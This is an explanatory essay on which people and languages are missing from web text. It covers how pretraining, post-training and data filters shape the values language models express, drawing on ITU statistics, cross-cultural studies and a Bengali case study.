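# People and cultures missing from the web, and what language models learn about human values

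## Who is missing from the web, and how a model comes to express values

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. Systems such as ChatGPT and Claude run on models of this kind, and the models get their abilities from a very large collection of existing text, most of it from the internet. People who do not use the internet have written almost none of that text. ITU (2026) puts their number at 2 billion; the other 6.3 billion, 76% of the world's population, are online. (ITU is the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for digital technologies. The World Bank republishes its series on internet use.)

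People now ask language models how to deal with a sick parent, a debt or a quarrel with a neighbour, so it matters whose values the answers express. The worry that they express the values of whoever wrote the training text combines three claims: that a group is missing from the data, that the model's values differ from the group's, and that the absence causes the difference. Each claim needs its own evidence, and counts of internet users bear only on the first. If a missing group holds much the same values as neighbours who write a lot, its absence may have little effect on the model's values. A company can also train a model to express values that differ from those of a group that is well represented on the web.

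### The offline population

People who do not use the internet, as ITU counts them, are far from a random sample of humanity. In 2026, by ITU's estimates, 93% of people in high-income countries are online, against 32% in low-income countries. The share is 82% in urban areas and 63% in rural ones, 79% among men and 74% among women, and 86% among people aged 15 to 24 against 74% for everyone else. These gaps compound, and ITU's *Measuring digital development* (2025) put internet use among rural people in low-income countries at 14% in 2025. Of all offline people, 96% live in low- and middle-income countries, according to ITU's *Global number of Internet users increases, but disparities deepen key digital divides* (2025).

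Most people who are offline live within range of a mobile signal. Networks of 3G or better reach 97% of the world's population, so people outside that range make up at most about an eighth of those offline. Price is one obstacle. In the least developed countries, a basic mobile data plan costs 6.1% of average income, roughly three times the usual affordability target of 2%. Owning a phone doesn't guarantee internet use either. In Africa in 2025, 66% of people aged ten and over owned a mobile phone, while 36% of the population used the internet.

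Our World in Data's *Share of the population using the Internet* (2026) defines an internet user broadly, as anyone who has used the internet in the last three months, on any device. A farmer who watched one football clip on his nephew's phone in February counts as online in April, even though he has added no text to the web.

The estimates are also less certain than they look. Relatively few countries pay for household surveys of internet use, so ITU (2025) fills the gaps with statistical models based on mobile subscriptions, prices and income per head. The figure for the current year is a projection. Surveys rarely include children under five, so ITU advises particular caution with the headcounts.

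It is therefore a mistake to compare one year's edition with the next. ITU's *Internet use continues to grow, but universality remains elusive* (2024) gave 27% for low-income countries, the 2025 edition gave 23%, and the next gave 32%. It is hard to believe that so many people left the internet and then came back. Equally oddly, the urban share fell from 85% to 82% between the last two editions while the world share rose. ITU revises past years as new data arrive, and the revisions are large. It raised its count of internet users in 2024 from 5.5 billion to 5.8 billion, a correction bigger than the 240 million new users it reported for 2025. The 2026 press release revises the world totals for 2025 but not the low-income figure. The low-income average can also move when a populous country changes income groups, because ITU uses the World Bank's classification, which is updated every year.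 The safe reading is that about a third of people in low-income countries are online.

The long trend is much clearer, and it matters for training data because old pages stay on the web. According to *La tasa de personas conectadas a internet en el mundo* (2026), a report on the ITU figures in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, about 15% of the world's population was online in 2005, and the share passed a quarter in 2009 and half in 2019. A forum thread from 2008 was therefore written when more than three in four people were offline, and someone who first went online in 2023 has had only three years to add to the web.

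### Four ways of being absent

Being offline is the most obvious way to be missing from a model's data. There are three other ways, so a person who gets online may still be missing.

Many people who are online publish nothing. Pew Research Center (2024) found that about half of American adults on TikTok had never posted a video, and that the most active quarter had made 98% of the group's public videos. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, reported in 2026 that 49% of adults on social media post, share or comment, down from 61% in 2024. Both countries are rich, and TikTok is video, so the exact proportions do not apply to web text in Malawi or Nepal. ITU's statistics on digital skills do not show how many people there publish, because the "digital content creation" category includes anyone who uses copy and paste or enters a simple formula in a spreadsheet, as well as people who upload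 something of their own.

Other people regularly express themselves online, but in forms that never reach a training collection, such as voice notes, conversations in private groups, or writing in a language that software supports badly. Communication is internet users' strongest skill in every country that ITU has data for, and at least three-quarters of users in each have recently done something like make a call over the internet, send a file in a message or take part in a social network. Very little of this is accessible to crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. A language or culture is poorly digitised when it has little digital text or speech relative to its number of people. Speakers of such a language may well use English or French when writing for strangers, so their text exists but their language is missing from it, along with whatever they would only have written in that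 language.

Finally, some people publish text on the web, but developers discard it before training. They run the collected pages through quality filters, which are rules or classifiers that remove pages judged to be spam, boilerplate or bad writing, and these filters may treat languages differently.

The distinction matters in practice because the remedies have nothing in common. A cheaper data plan does nothing for a page that a filter has already deleted, and a developer can repair a filter without anyone laying a cable. It also matters because the losses multiply. Suppose, with invented figures for everything except access, that a quarter of internet users publish anything, in rich and poor countries alike. Suppose that the share of those who publish in a form and language that crawlers pick up is 80% in high-income countries and 50% in low-income ones, and that filters keep 90% and 50%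 of what is left. The part of the population whose words reach the model is then

- high-income: 0.93 × 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 17%
- low-income: 0.32 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2%

The gap is three to one in internet access but more than eight to one in the data. The true figures could be smaller or larger, but internet access alone is still a poor guide to who is in the data.

People who are absent in all four ways still appear in the text because others write about them. Anthropologists describe their marriages, aid agencies report on their harvests, and newspapers cover their floods and elections. A model can therefore learn a good deal about a village where nobody has ever posted anything online, but all of it is in the third person and weighted towards whatever brought the outsiders there. A reader of such text learns what a dowry is more easily than how a mother in that village would talk her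 son out of a bad match.

### Pretraining and post-training

Model training has two main stages, and values can enter at either.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is usually a word or part of a word. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that did come next slightly more probable. It does this over trillions of tokens. Nobody enters human values by hand at this stage.

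Frequency enters through the way the program scores each prediction. If the model gave the correct continuation a probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, which is small when *p* is near 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. Imagine that the collection holds a thousand passages in which a grown daughter has to choose between a job far away and staying near her parents. In 900 she takes the job and in 100 she stays. (Treat each outcome as a single token, to keep the sum simple.) If the model gives "takes the job" a probability *p*, its average penalty over the thousand passages is

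−0.9 log *p* − 0.1 log(1 − *p*).

With natural logarithms, this comes to 0.69 when *p* is 0.5, 0.47 when *p* is 0.99, and its minimum of about 0.33 when *p* is exactly 0.9. Training therefore pushes the model towards the proportions in the text, which are proportions of passages rather than people. The sum is the same whether 900 writers or nine produced the 900 passages, and people who wrote nothing have no effect on it.

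The way a system generates text can then widen the common view's lead. If it always picks the most probable continuation, every answer will have the daughter take the distant job, even though a tenth of the passages have her stay home. A system that draws at random according to the probabilities will have her stay home in one answer out of ten. Developers often choose a setting between the two, so the common view appears more often in the answers than in the text.

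The model can still express the rarer view. Its probabilities depend on all the preceding text, so a passage that opens in a particular district or language can make the rarer view the more likely one, provided that the collection held enough such passages for the model to learn the pattern. The views of a poorly digitised culture are rare overall, and there may also be too little text for the model to connect them with the district or language.

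A model fresh from pretraining only continues text. Given a question, it may well write five more, as if continuing an exam paper. In post-training, developers train it to answer, using examples of good replies, ratings that compare replies, and rewards for getting tasks right. This training shifts the probabilities of what the model writes again, so the finished model can end up rarely expressing an opinion that is very common on the web, or normally using a tone that few people use online.

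A finished model's answers reflect both pretraining and post-training, which is the main difficulty in showing that a group's absence from the web causes those answers to differ from what the group believes. They may differ because the group wrote little, because the people who rated the model's replies came from elsewhere, or because the company had a written policy on the subject. Better evidence would come from questioning the same model before and after post-training, or from training two models that differ only in whether the group's text was included.

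### Three senses of "learning values"

Saying that a model has "learned" a group's values can mean that it can describe them, expresses them by default, or acts on them. A model's default values are the value judgements it expresses when nobody has told it whose view to take.

In an invented case, a model is asked what families in a certain farming district expect of a grown daughter. It correctly replies that she should live close to her parents and nurse them when they are old. It learned this from two ethnographies and an aid agency's report. A woman from the district then writes to the model, without mentioning where she lives, that her father is ill and a firm in the capital has offered her a job. The model advises her to take the job and look into paid care. Later she gives it access to her email and calendar and asks it to handle the week's messages. It accepts the firm's invitation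 to visit and moves her father's hospital appointment to make room. The model can describe the district's values accurately, but it does not express them in its advice or act on them when it manages her calendar.

Whether the system should have done either is a separate question, and she may have been hoping for that advice. But the case shows why being missing from the web need not hurt all three abilities equally. A system can describe a culture using a few good texts by outsiders. Its default values depend on what is common across the whole collection and on post-training. What it does with a calendar also depends on how its developers trained it to carry out tasks, and its stated opinions are weak evidence of what it will do.

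The same goes for tests. A persona prompt, which instructs a model to answer as a member of a named group, mostly tests whether the model can describe that group. A survey question asked without a persona tests the model's default values, or at least those it states on a questionnaire. Finding out which values it acts on requires giving it a real choice and observing what it does.

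## Do people who are offline hold different values?

Suppose that in some country 60% of internet users and 40% of non-users agree that a daughter should choose her own husband. A pollster who reaches only internet users will report 60%. If 24% of the population is offline, as in the world as a whole, the true figure is 0.76 × 60 + 0.24 × 40 = 55.2%, so the pollster is 4.8 points too high. If 68% is offline, as in low-income countries, the true figure is 46.4%, so the pollster is 13.6 points too high and wrongly reports that most people agree.

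Survey statisticians call this coverage error: the error in an estimate that comes from leaving part of the population out of the source. For an average, the formula is short:

error = offline share × (users' average − non-users' average)

The size of the difference between internet users' and non-users' answers matters as much as the share of people who are offline. If the two groups were two points apart instead of twenty, leaving out 68% of the population would move the result by only 1.4 points. ITU's figures give only the share. Measuring the difference requires asking both groups the same questions, usually by interviewing people at home.

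Even then the match with training data is loose, because pollsters count as users the many people who are online and publish nothing.

### Opinions about the internet

*Internet Connectivity Seen as Having Positive Impact on Life in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Silver and Johnson, 2018), a Pew Research Center report, draws on face-to-face interviews with 6,795 people in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Tanzania. The interviews took place in early 2017, when a median of 41% of adults across the six countries used the internet. In Ghana, 72% of users and 54% of non-users thought the spread of the internet was good for the economy, a gap of 18 points. Since 61% of Ghanaians were offline, the formula predicts that a poll of users alone would be 0.61 × 18 ≈ 11 points too high. Subtracting 11 points from 72% gives a national figure of 61%, which matches the full survey.

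South Africa is close to the invented example. There, 53% of internet users said the internet was a good influence on the country's morality, compared with 42% of non-users. With 41% of adults offline, the figure for all adults works out at about 48.5%, so an online poll would probably have shown a majority holding this view when fewer than half of adults did.

But the South African question is about the internet, even though it contains the word "morality". Two people can agree completely about honesty, sex and what children owe their parents, and still disagree about whether phones are corrupting the young. Unsurprisingly, people who use a technology also think better of it. Silver and Johnson found that age, gender, income and education made little difference to these opinions, so poverty is unlikely to explain the gap, but familiarity might. In Britain in 2013, users and non-users differed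 widely on a question that had nothing to do with moral values: 59% of non-users feared that they might break new technologies, against 14% of users, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Internet users are very positive about technology*.

Questions about corruption have a similar problem. BBG's *Africa — On and Off the Data Highway* describes Gallup polling in five African countries for the US government's international broadcasting agency. Ivorians who had read news online scored 70 out of 100 on an index of perceived corruption, compared with 55 for those who hadn't. Both groups may detest bribery equally, and the online news readers may have read about more of it. An index of civic engagement, covering volunteering and helping others, is closer to a measure of values. Ethiopians who had ever been online scored 45 on it, and the rest scored 30. BBG presents this as an effect of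 internet access. However, internet users in these countries are younger, better educated and more urban, and Ethiopians with a secondary education were more engaged, so schooling could explain the gap.

### Values, before and after controls

In Latin America, internet users tend to be richer, better educated and more urban than non-users. Americas Quarterly's *Internet in the Americas* uses the AmericasBarometer, a survey carried out in more than 20 countries every two years. In 2014, 69% of the richest fifth of Latin Americans used the internet several times a week, compared with 13.5% of the poorest fifth. The figure was 76% for people with higher education and 3% for those with no schooling, and 48% in towns and 22% in the countryside. A raw comparison of users and non-users therefore largely compares educated city people with poor villagers. Researchers deal with this by adding controls,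 which means using a regression to compare people of similar age, schooling, income and so on.

The AmericasBarometer measures political tolerance, which can reasonably be called a value, by whether respondents think people who harshly criticise the country's system of government should have basic political rights. Tolerance rose with internet use, from people who never went online to those who did so daily, and the relationship held after controlling for education, wealth, age, gender and location. Americas Quarterly does not give the size of the gap, so it could be large, or so slight that it was detectable only because the sample was big.

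In the United States, the evidence is more mixed. The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, included questions on internet use in its rounds from 2000 to 2006. Where users and non-users differed, users were usually more tolerant of diverse views. But on most questions there was either no difference or one that age, education, race, gender or income could explain, and heavier use did not always go with more openness. In the late 1990s, Pew Research Center had found American internet users slightly more conservative than non-users. These findings don't strictly conflict, since someone can be both conservative and tolerant, but they are a reason not to assume that the gap always points the same way.

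*The Impact of Schwartz's Cultural Value Types on ICT Use* (Bagchi and Kirs, 2009) is the widest comparison. It uses data from 49 countries in the World Values Survey (WVS), a repeated survey of values with nationally representative samples. The interviews date from 2005 to 2008 and cover 76,303 people, of whom about 50,000 answered every question the analysis needed. The questions follow the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who sorts values into ten types, such as tradition, security and self-direction. Respondents heard a short description of a person, such as someone to whom tradition is important, and rated from 1 to 6 how much they resembled that person. Bagchi and Kirs then tested whether the answers predicted who had used the internet in the past week.

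Before controls, all eight value types tested were related to whether people had been online. After controlling for age, sex, education, income and employment, people who valued new ideas, adventure, success or a good time were still more likely to have been online, and people who valued tradition were still less likely. Valuing security or proper behaviour was also associated with being less likely to have been online, but only weakly, and wanting to be rich made no detectable difference. The relationship with tradition was more than twice as strong in developing countries as in developed ones.

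So a small gap remains. In this kind of regression, each extra point on the tradition scale multiplies the odds of having been online by e^(−0.083), or about 0.92, and each step up the study's education scale multiplies them by e^(0.389), or about 1.48. One step of education thus offsets nearly five points of tradition, which is almost the whole distance from "not at all like me" to "very much like me". If answers in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.3 points (a guess), the tradition coefficient implies that users and non-users who are otherwise alike differ by about 0.083 × 1.3² ≈ 0.14 points on the six-point scale, which is probably less than the difference between any two neighbours.

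The study has two serious limits for this question. First, Bagchi and Kirs left out benevolence (concern for people one deals with every day) and universalism (tolerance, justice and the welfare of everyone), because they saw no clear reason why these should affect the use of technology. Most people would ask about these values first if they wanted to know whether two groups had the same morals. Second, the data are old. More than three-quarters of humanity was offline at the time of the interviews, so the typical person was a non-user. Non-users today are a minority, poorer and more rural than the rest, and their values may differ more from those of users than they did then.

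### What the controls are for

Even if the gap in values between people online and offline disappears after controlling for factors such as age and income, the missing people are still a problem, because the coverage error depends on the raw gap. If a widow in the hills is offline because she is poor and values tradition because she is old, her view of tradition is still absent from the web.

Controls do show whether data from people who are online are enough to correct the error. In one American survey, people with internet access at home rated their own finances and the nation's more favorably than people without it. *Economic characteristics of internet and non-internet users and implications for web-based surveys* reports that these differences disappeared after controls for income, age and region. In that case a pollster can correct an online sample by weighting its poorer and older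 members more heavily, until the sample matches the population. If controls remove only part of a gap, weighting removes only part of the error. Suppose that in the invented example age and income account for 15 of the 20 points. Weighting removes those 15, and with 68% of the population offline the error falls from 13.6 points to 3.4.

Web text is much harder to weight, because a page rarely comes with its writer's age and income. Weighting also depends on having enough people from each group online. In the AmericasBarometer, 3% of people with no schooling were regular internet users, so each of them would have to represent more than thirty others. These regular users are also not typical of people with no schooling.

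Another approach is to ask people who are online about the people they know. Feehan and Cobb (2019), in *Using an online sample to estimate the size of an offline population*, interviewed more than 15,000 Facebook users in Brazil, Colombia, Great Britain, Indonesia and the United States. One randomly chosen group said how many people they had shared food or drink with the day before, and the other group said how many they had talked to face to face. Everyone then answered questions about the three companions who first came to mind, including whether they used the internet and whether they used Facebook. The estimate follows from

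internet users = Facebook users × (average number of companions online ÷ average number of companions on Facebook)

A hypothetical country of 20 million people has 10 million Facebook users, who each ate yesterday with an average of 4 people who are online, 2.5 of them on Facebook. The formula gives 10 × 4 ÷ 2.5 = 16 million internet users, which leaves 4 million people offline. Dividing by 2.5 corrects for several respondents reporting the same person. The formula assumes that internet users in general eat with Facebook users as often as Facebook users eat with each other, which would be wrong if, for example, people arranged a lot of dinners on Facebook. The answers about meals were more consistent with each other than the answers about conversations.

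Asking people whether their relatives go online is a cheap way to count offline people, but it does not reveal those relatives' values. A man knows whether his mother uses the internet, but his account of her views on marriage partly reflects his own beliefs about her.

### Foragers, herders and small farmers

National surveys reach few people who live by hunting, herding or shifting cultivation. The researchers who do reach them tend to be anthropologists. Their experiments compare whole societies that have contributed almost nothing to the web with the populations that psychologists usually study, known as WEIRD (Western, Educated, Industrialised, Rich and Democratic). The experiments do not sort people by internet use.

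*“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) reports the results of ultimatum games played by 564 pairs in 15 small-scale societies in 12 countries. One player, the proposer, receives a sum of money, here worth at least a day's wages, and offers part of it to an anonymous partner. If the partner accepts, they split the money as proposed. If not, neither gets anything. A partner who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who expected this would offer almost nothing. University students instead offer 40% to 45% on average, and they refuse offers of 20% about half the time.

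Neither did people in any of the 15 societies, but beyond that they played very differently from students and from each other. These are some of the results that Henrich and colleagues report:

| Society | Average offer | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|
| Aché (Paraguay) | 48% | 0 of 51 |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Gnau (Papua New Guinea) | 38% | 10 of 25 |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | 37% | 0 of 70 |
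| Hadza (Tanzania) | 33% | 13 of 55 |
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26% | 1 of 21 |

In the Indonesian village of Lamalera, the average offer was 57%. Among the Au and Gnau, people refused offers above 50% nearly as often as offers below it. Most Machiguenga offers were under 30%, and only one person turned one down.

The simple average of the 15 societies' average offers is about 39%, close to the students' 40% to 45%. By the coverage-error formula, leaving out all these societies would therefore cause almost no error in the overall average. But a student sample would miss how widely the societies' averages vary, from 25% to 57%. Training data could have a similar gap, so a model might come close to the world average on some question and still show no trace of the view that people in a particular place hold.

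Differences in economic life explained a good part of the variation. Offers were higher where people bought and sold more in markets and where making a living required more cooperation outside the family. An individual's age, sex or wealth did not consistently predict how they played, within societies or across them. This limits what weighting can correct, because counting the poorer students in Pittsburgh more heavily would not reproduce the results from the Peruvian Amazon.

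Some of the samples are tiny (ten pairs each for the Kazakhs and the Torguud of Mongolia), and a society's average can hide large differences within it. Hadza in a large camp offered 40% on average, while those in small camps offered 27%. How people divide a windfall with a stranger also reflects only a small part of their morals.

A second group of field researchers, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, studied blame in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (2016). They told stories of wrongdoing to people in eight small-scale societies and two Western ones, Los Angeles and the rural European community of Storozhnitsa. In one story, a man takes someone else's bag from a market, either on purpose or because it looks like his own. In another, he puts insecticide into the water supply, either knowing it is poisonous or believing it is safe. Across the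 ten societies combined, people judged deliberate acts about five times as severely as accidental ones, according to Live Science's *Right or Wrong?*. Intent mattered most in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and much less on the Fijian island of Yasawa and among the Himba, who are herders in southern Africa, and the Hadza. In some places, people judged the man who poisoned the water by mistake as harshly, or nearly as harshly, as one who did it knowingly.

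Barrett himself later argued against dividing cultures into those that care about intentions and those that do not. In *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, Barrett and Saxe (2021) pointed out that the societies in the 2016 results differed only modestly in the overall weight they gave to intent. Differences in how they judged particular stories accounted for about twice as much of the variation. Every society excused a punch for some reasons, such as self-defence. Barrett and Saxe also cite fieldwork in Madagascar, where people hold that incest brings crop failure and dead children whether or not the couple knew they were related. The same people distinguish carefully between killing a neighbour's chicken by accident, which calls for an apology and compensation, and killing it on purpose, which involves the village assembly.

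The revised account still includes real differences in values, but they depend on the situation. A model that had learned "people in Madagascar don't care about intentions" would misjudge the case of the chicken. To get both cases right, it would need text detailed enough to include both.

People in small-scale societies also don't reliably give the answers an outsider would expect from "traditional" people. *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports that a farming population in Nicaragua showed high acceptance of utilitarian answers to trolley problems, dilemmas in which one person's death would save several others.

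### What happens as people come online

Staying offline might keep people traditional, traditional people might be less interested in getting online, or being old, poor and rural might make people both traditional and offline. The Latin American data can't distinguish between these explanations, and Americas Quarterly reports that there is no direct evidence of internet use changing attitudes there. Some European evidence suggests that values affect who gets online. *Can ‘Openness-to-change’ and ‘Conservation’ Values Predict the Diffusion of the Internet* (Blekesaune, 2019) found that home internet had spread further by 2014 in regions where people valued self-direction, even after controls for regional wealth and population density. But a comparison of 159 regions is weak evidence about individuals, and a family that can't afford a data plan may stay offline whatever its values.

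*(Mis-)information technology* is the best attempt to isolate the effect of going online. It uses surveys by the African research network Afrobarometer, from 25 countries between 2011 and 2018, and an instrumental variable, which is something that affects people's opinions only by changing whether they use the internet. Lightning is a good example because it knocks out mobile networks whatever the politics of the people using them. Getting news from the internet lowered people's demand for democracy and their sense of how much of it they had. If the instrument is sound, going online does change political values, though the tolerance of internet users in Latin America would suggest a change in the other direction.

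Coverage error depends a good deal on whether newcomers to the web change their values. In the invented country, 68% of people are offline. If half of them go online and keep their views, the share of users who agree that a daughter should choose her husband drops from 60% to 49.7%, while the national figure stays at 46.4%. The error shrinks from 13.6 points to 3.3. If they adopt the views of existing users, the share among users stays at 60%, the national figure rises to 53.2%, and the error is 6.8 points. Newcomers therefore do more to correct the record if they keep their values, provided that they write online.

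Internet access is spreading to people who lacked it. Across 16 African countries, the share of people getting news from the internet or social media at least a few times a week rose from 22% to 38% in five years, with big gains among rural people, women and the less educated, according to Good Authority's *Africans are embracing digital media but they're wary of the downsides*. It is less clear whether these newcomers resemble earlier users. Bolsover, Dutton and colleagues (2013), in *Social Foundations of the Internet in China and the New Internet World*, surveyed 11,225 internet users in more than 60 countries in 2012. Users in countries where the internet was new and growing fast, such as Brazil, China and Egypt, generally supported free expression and online privacy, as did users in early-adopting countries. They also contributed about three times as much content as users in early-adopting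 countries.

However, these respondents had signed up to online survey panels, and the survey's nine languages did not include Portuguese or Hindi. The 305 Brazilians and 507 Indians therefore answered in a language other than their country's main one, and people who can do that were probably more like earlier users to begin with.

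## Bengali web text and the filters that remove pages before training

Bengali has about 285 million speakers, 242 million of them native. It is the official language of Bangladesh, and its literature goes back more than 1,400 years. *Structural Silence* (Roy and Roy, 2026) uses Bengali as a case study because a lack of speakers or writing cannot explain how little of the language appears in the text models learn from.

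### From speakers to pages

Many training collections start from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that copies web pages in bulk and gives the copies away. Common Crawl acknowledges that its data has always been biased towards English. A simple ratio gives the size of the bias for each language:

representation ratio = language's share of pages ÷ its speakers' share of the world's population

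A ratio of 1 means that a language has as many pages as its number of speakers would suggest. Bengali made up 0.1075% of Common Crawl according to Vaidya, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Indic Language Capabilities in LLMs*, and 285 million people are about 3.4% of a world population of 8.3 billion. English made up 40.58% of the pages in the July 2026 crawl, according to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026), and *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) puts English speakers at 18.5% of humanity. The ratios are therefore

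- Bengali: 0.1075 ÷ 3.43 ≈ 0.03
- English: 40.58 ÷ 18.5 ≈ 2.2

Per speaker, English has about 70 times as many pages.

The two page shares come from different crawls, so the 70 is rough. Later sources agree on the order of magnitude for Bengali. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) places it among the languages that each make up between 0.1% and 1% of Common Crawl. W3Techs' *Usage of Bengali as content language broken down by web panels* (2026), which counts websites rather than pages, found Bengali on less than 0.1% of websites. Roy and Roy give "fewer than 0.5%", which is correct but a loose upper bound. Their figure of 4% for Bengali speakers' share of the world's population is too high, since 242 million native speakers are 3%.

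English is not the most overrepresented language by this measure. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of models' proficiency in 30 languages, lists page shares and speaker numbers that allow the same calculation for other languages. The Hindi and Telugu rows below use Vaidya and colleagues' page shares and their counts of speakers in India.

| Language | Share of pages | Speakers' share of world population | Ratio |
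|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 1.15% | 0.12% | 9.5 |
| Finnish | 0.37% | 0.07% | 5.6 |
| German | 5.98% | 1.6% | 3.7 |
| English | 40.58% | 18.5% | 2.2 |
| Arabic | 0.65% | 4.5% | 0.15 |
| Nepali | 0.053% | 0.39% | 0.14 |
| Bengali | 0.11% | 3.4% | 0.03 |
| Hindi | 0.20% | 6.4% | 0.03 |
| Telugu | 0.018% | 0.98% | 0.02 |

Ten million Czech speakers have about ten times as many pages as 285 million Bengali speakers. The English ratio in the table is modest partly because so many people speak English as a second language and write little in it. If we counted only native speakers, and they were, say, 5% of humanity, the ratio would be about 8.

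Internet access explains only a small part of why Bengali is so scarce on the web. Roy and Roy report that 47.2% of people in Bangladesh used the internet at the end of 2024, roughly two-thirds of the world rate. If access were the only cause, and Indian speakers of Bengali were online at a similar rate, the ratio would be about 0.67, but it is about twenty times lower. The rest of the gap must come from Bengali speakers who are online but publish nothing, write in English, or write in places crawlers cannot reach. Roy and Roy also blame the economics of publishing and a lack of sustained investment in Bengali content.

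Roy and Roy count training tokens rather than pages, and estimate that there are 67 English tokens for each Bengali one. They compared 2 trillion English tokens in one collection with 30 billion Bengali tokens in another, Sangraha, and say the result shows only the order of magnitude. It probably understates the gap, because Sangraha is a collection of Indian-language text, and Common Crawl has nearly 380 English pages for each Bengali one. Bengali tokens also hold less content, because programs that split text into tokens work best on the Latin alphabet. In Roy and Roy's illustration, the phrase "list index out of range" takes 5 tokens in English and 13 in Bengali. If that were typical, 30 billion Bengali tokens would hold about as much as 12 billion English ones.

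Developers can change these proportions after the crawl. Vaidya and colleagues report that Indian languages make up 7.72% of the multilingual version of C4, which Google made by processing Common Crawl, compared with 0.47% of the crawl itself. But they found that when developers add text for an Indian language, it is usually Hindi. Meta's Llama 3.1 supports seven languages besides English, and Hindi is the only Indian one.

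Models tend to be weaker in languages that make up a small share of web pages. Burkert and colleagues had models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back, and found a correlation of 0.86 between translation quality and the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl. The gap between languages is narrowing with each generation of models. However, how well a model translates Bengali doesn't establish whether it expresses the values of Bengali speakers.

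### Why language is a poor stand-in for being offline

The representation ratio counts people by language, so it does not measure how well training data covers the offline population. A Ugandan farmer who learned English at school and has never used the internet counts among the best-represented people in the world, despite having written nothing that a model could learn from. A lawyer in Dhaka who posts in Bengali every evening may have written thousands of pages but counts among the missing.

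The mistake matters when someone tries to fix the gap. If lawyers in Dhaka wrote ten times as much, the Bengali ratio would rise, but rural Bangladesh would be no better represented. In Bangladesh, 71.4% of people in towns use the internet, compared with 36.5% in the countryside. Together with the national figure, these rates imply that about five in six of those offline live in the countryside.

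Tagalog shows the reverse error. It has roughly 80 million speakers but so little web text that Burkert and colleagues put it in their lowest tier. They attribute this to the Philippine internet being mostly in English. Many Filipinos are therefore in the training data, but their text is counted as English. The ratio is most informative about people who can write in only one language, and even for them it counts pages, many of which may come from a few busy publishers.

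### What the text in small languages consists of

Fijian and Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, each account for about one in a million pages in Common Crawl. When a language has so little text online, a single publisher can supply much of it, and that publisher is often an outsider.

Translators have put the whole Bible into more than 700 languages, some of which have little other running text online. A model can learn the grammar of those languages from scripture, and it can also learn much about sacrifice and inheritance among ancient Israelites.

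Machine translation is another source. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, looked for sentences that appear on the web in many languages. The translations were poor enough to suggest that machines had made them, and they formed a large fraction of all the text in languages with few resources. The originals tended to be low-quality English pages of the kind written to attract advertising.

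Volunteers who do not speak a language also write encyclopedia articles in it. In 2020 readers discovered that an American teenager with no command of Scots had written thousands of articles in the Scots Wikipedia. Companies now generate text too. The Indian firm Sarvam found too little good text in Indian languages, so it used synthetic data (text produced by models) to make a training collection of 2 trillion tokens. Bengali was one of its ten Indian languages, so a model can have plenty of Bengali to learn from even if Bengalis write nothing new.

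The best figures on web text written by outsiders or powerful insiders are for governments. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) searched FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two public training collections made from Common Crawl, for pages from a list of state-owned or state-influenced news outlets. These outlets supplied 17.8% of Uyghur pages, 7.8% of Belarusian, 7.0% of Hausa, and 6.8% each of Khmer and Māori. Their share was only 1.0% in Russian and 0.2% in Chinese, because those languages have far more other writing. The audit included only languages with more than 100,000 pages, so it leaves out the smallest ones.

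State media vary in how much governments control them. About 85% of the Khmer state-media pages came from outlets under government control, compared with under 3% for Hausa, a language of Nigeria and Niger. Most of the other Hausa state-media pages probably came from foreign public broadcasters that run Hausa services, such as the BBC. A Hausa speaker may trust that journalism more than anything published at home, but an organisation in London still decides which stories to tell in Hausa and how to tell them.

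These sources can give a model outsiders' values in a community's own language. Suppose that 60% of the passages about a daughter and a distant job in some language come from native speakers, who have her take the job in 30% of cases. The other 40% are machine translations of English pages, where she takes it in 90%. Training pushes the model towards the mixture:

0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.54

Most native writers have the female character stay at home, but a model continuing a story in their language has her leave slightly more than half the time. Someone testing the model in that language might well mistake its answer for a local view.

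There is some evidence that this kind of text changes models. Li and colleagues cite Waight and colleagues (2026), who continued pretraining models on Chinese state-coordinated media and found that the models became more favourable to the Chinese government. But that text promotes a political attitude on purpose, and a translated page about houseplants would convey values much more weakly.

Machine-made text is also a problem in large languages. According to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), the share of pages with AI-generated or AI-edited text has grown faster in English than in other languages, lately by an extra 6 percentage points a year. However, the detectors are more accurate in some languages than in others, and an average over all non-English pages doesn't show the share for Bengali or Fijian.

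### How filters work, and what audits found

The order and details of filtering vary from one developer to another, but four steps are common.

**Language identification.** A program guesses each page's language from its sequences of letters, and developers keep the languages they want. For very small languages, mislabeled pages can outnumber real ones. Suppose one page in a million is Fijian, and the program always recognizes it but also labels one in 10,000 other pages as Fijian. A million pages then yield one Fijian page and about 100 others, so the "Fijian" collection is 99% something else. Bengali pages are much more common, so with the same error rate, about 1,075 of every 1,175 pages labeled Bengali would really be Bengali.

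For *Quality at a Glance* (2022), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues had people read samples from 205 single-language collections in five public datasets. At least 15 of the collections contained no usable text, and in many others fewer than half the sentences were acceptable. Bengali has a distinctive script, which helps programs identify it, but people also type it in Latin letters, especially in chat, and a program that expects the script may take such text for another language. Common Crawl worked with speakers' groups to build *CommonLID* (2026), a test set for checking language identifiers against real web pages in 109 languages.

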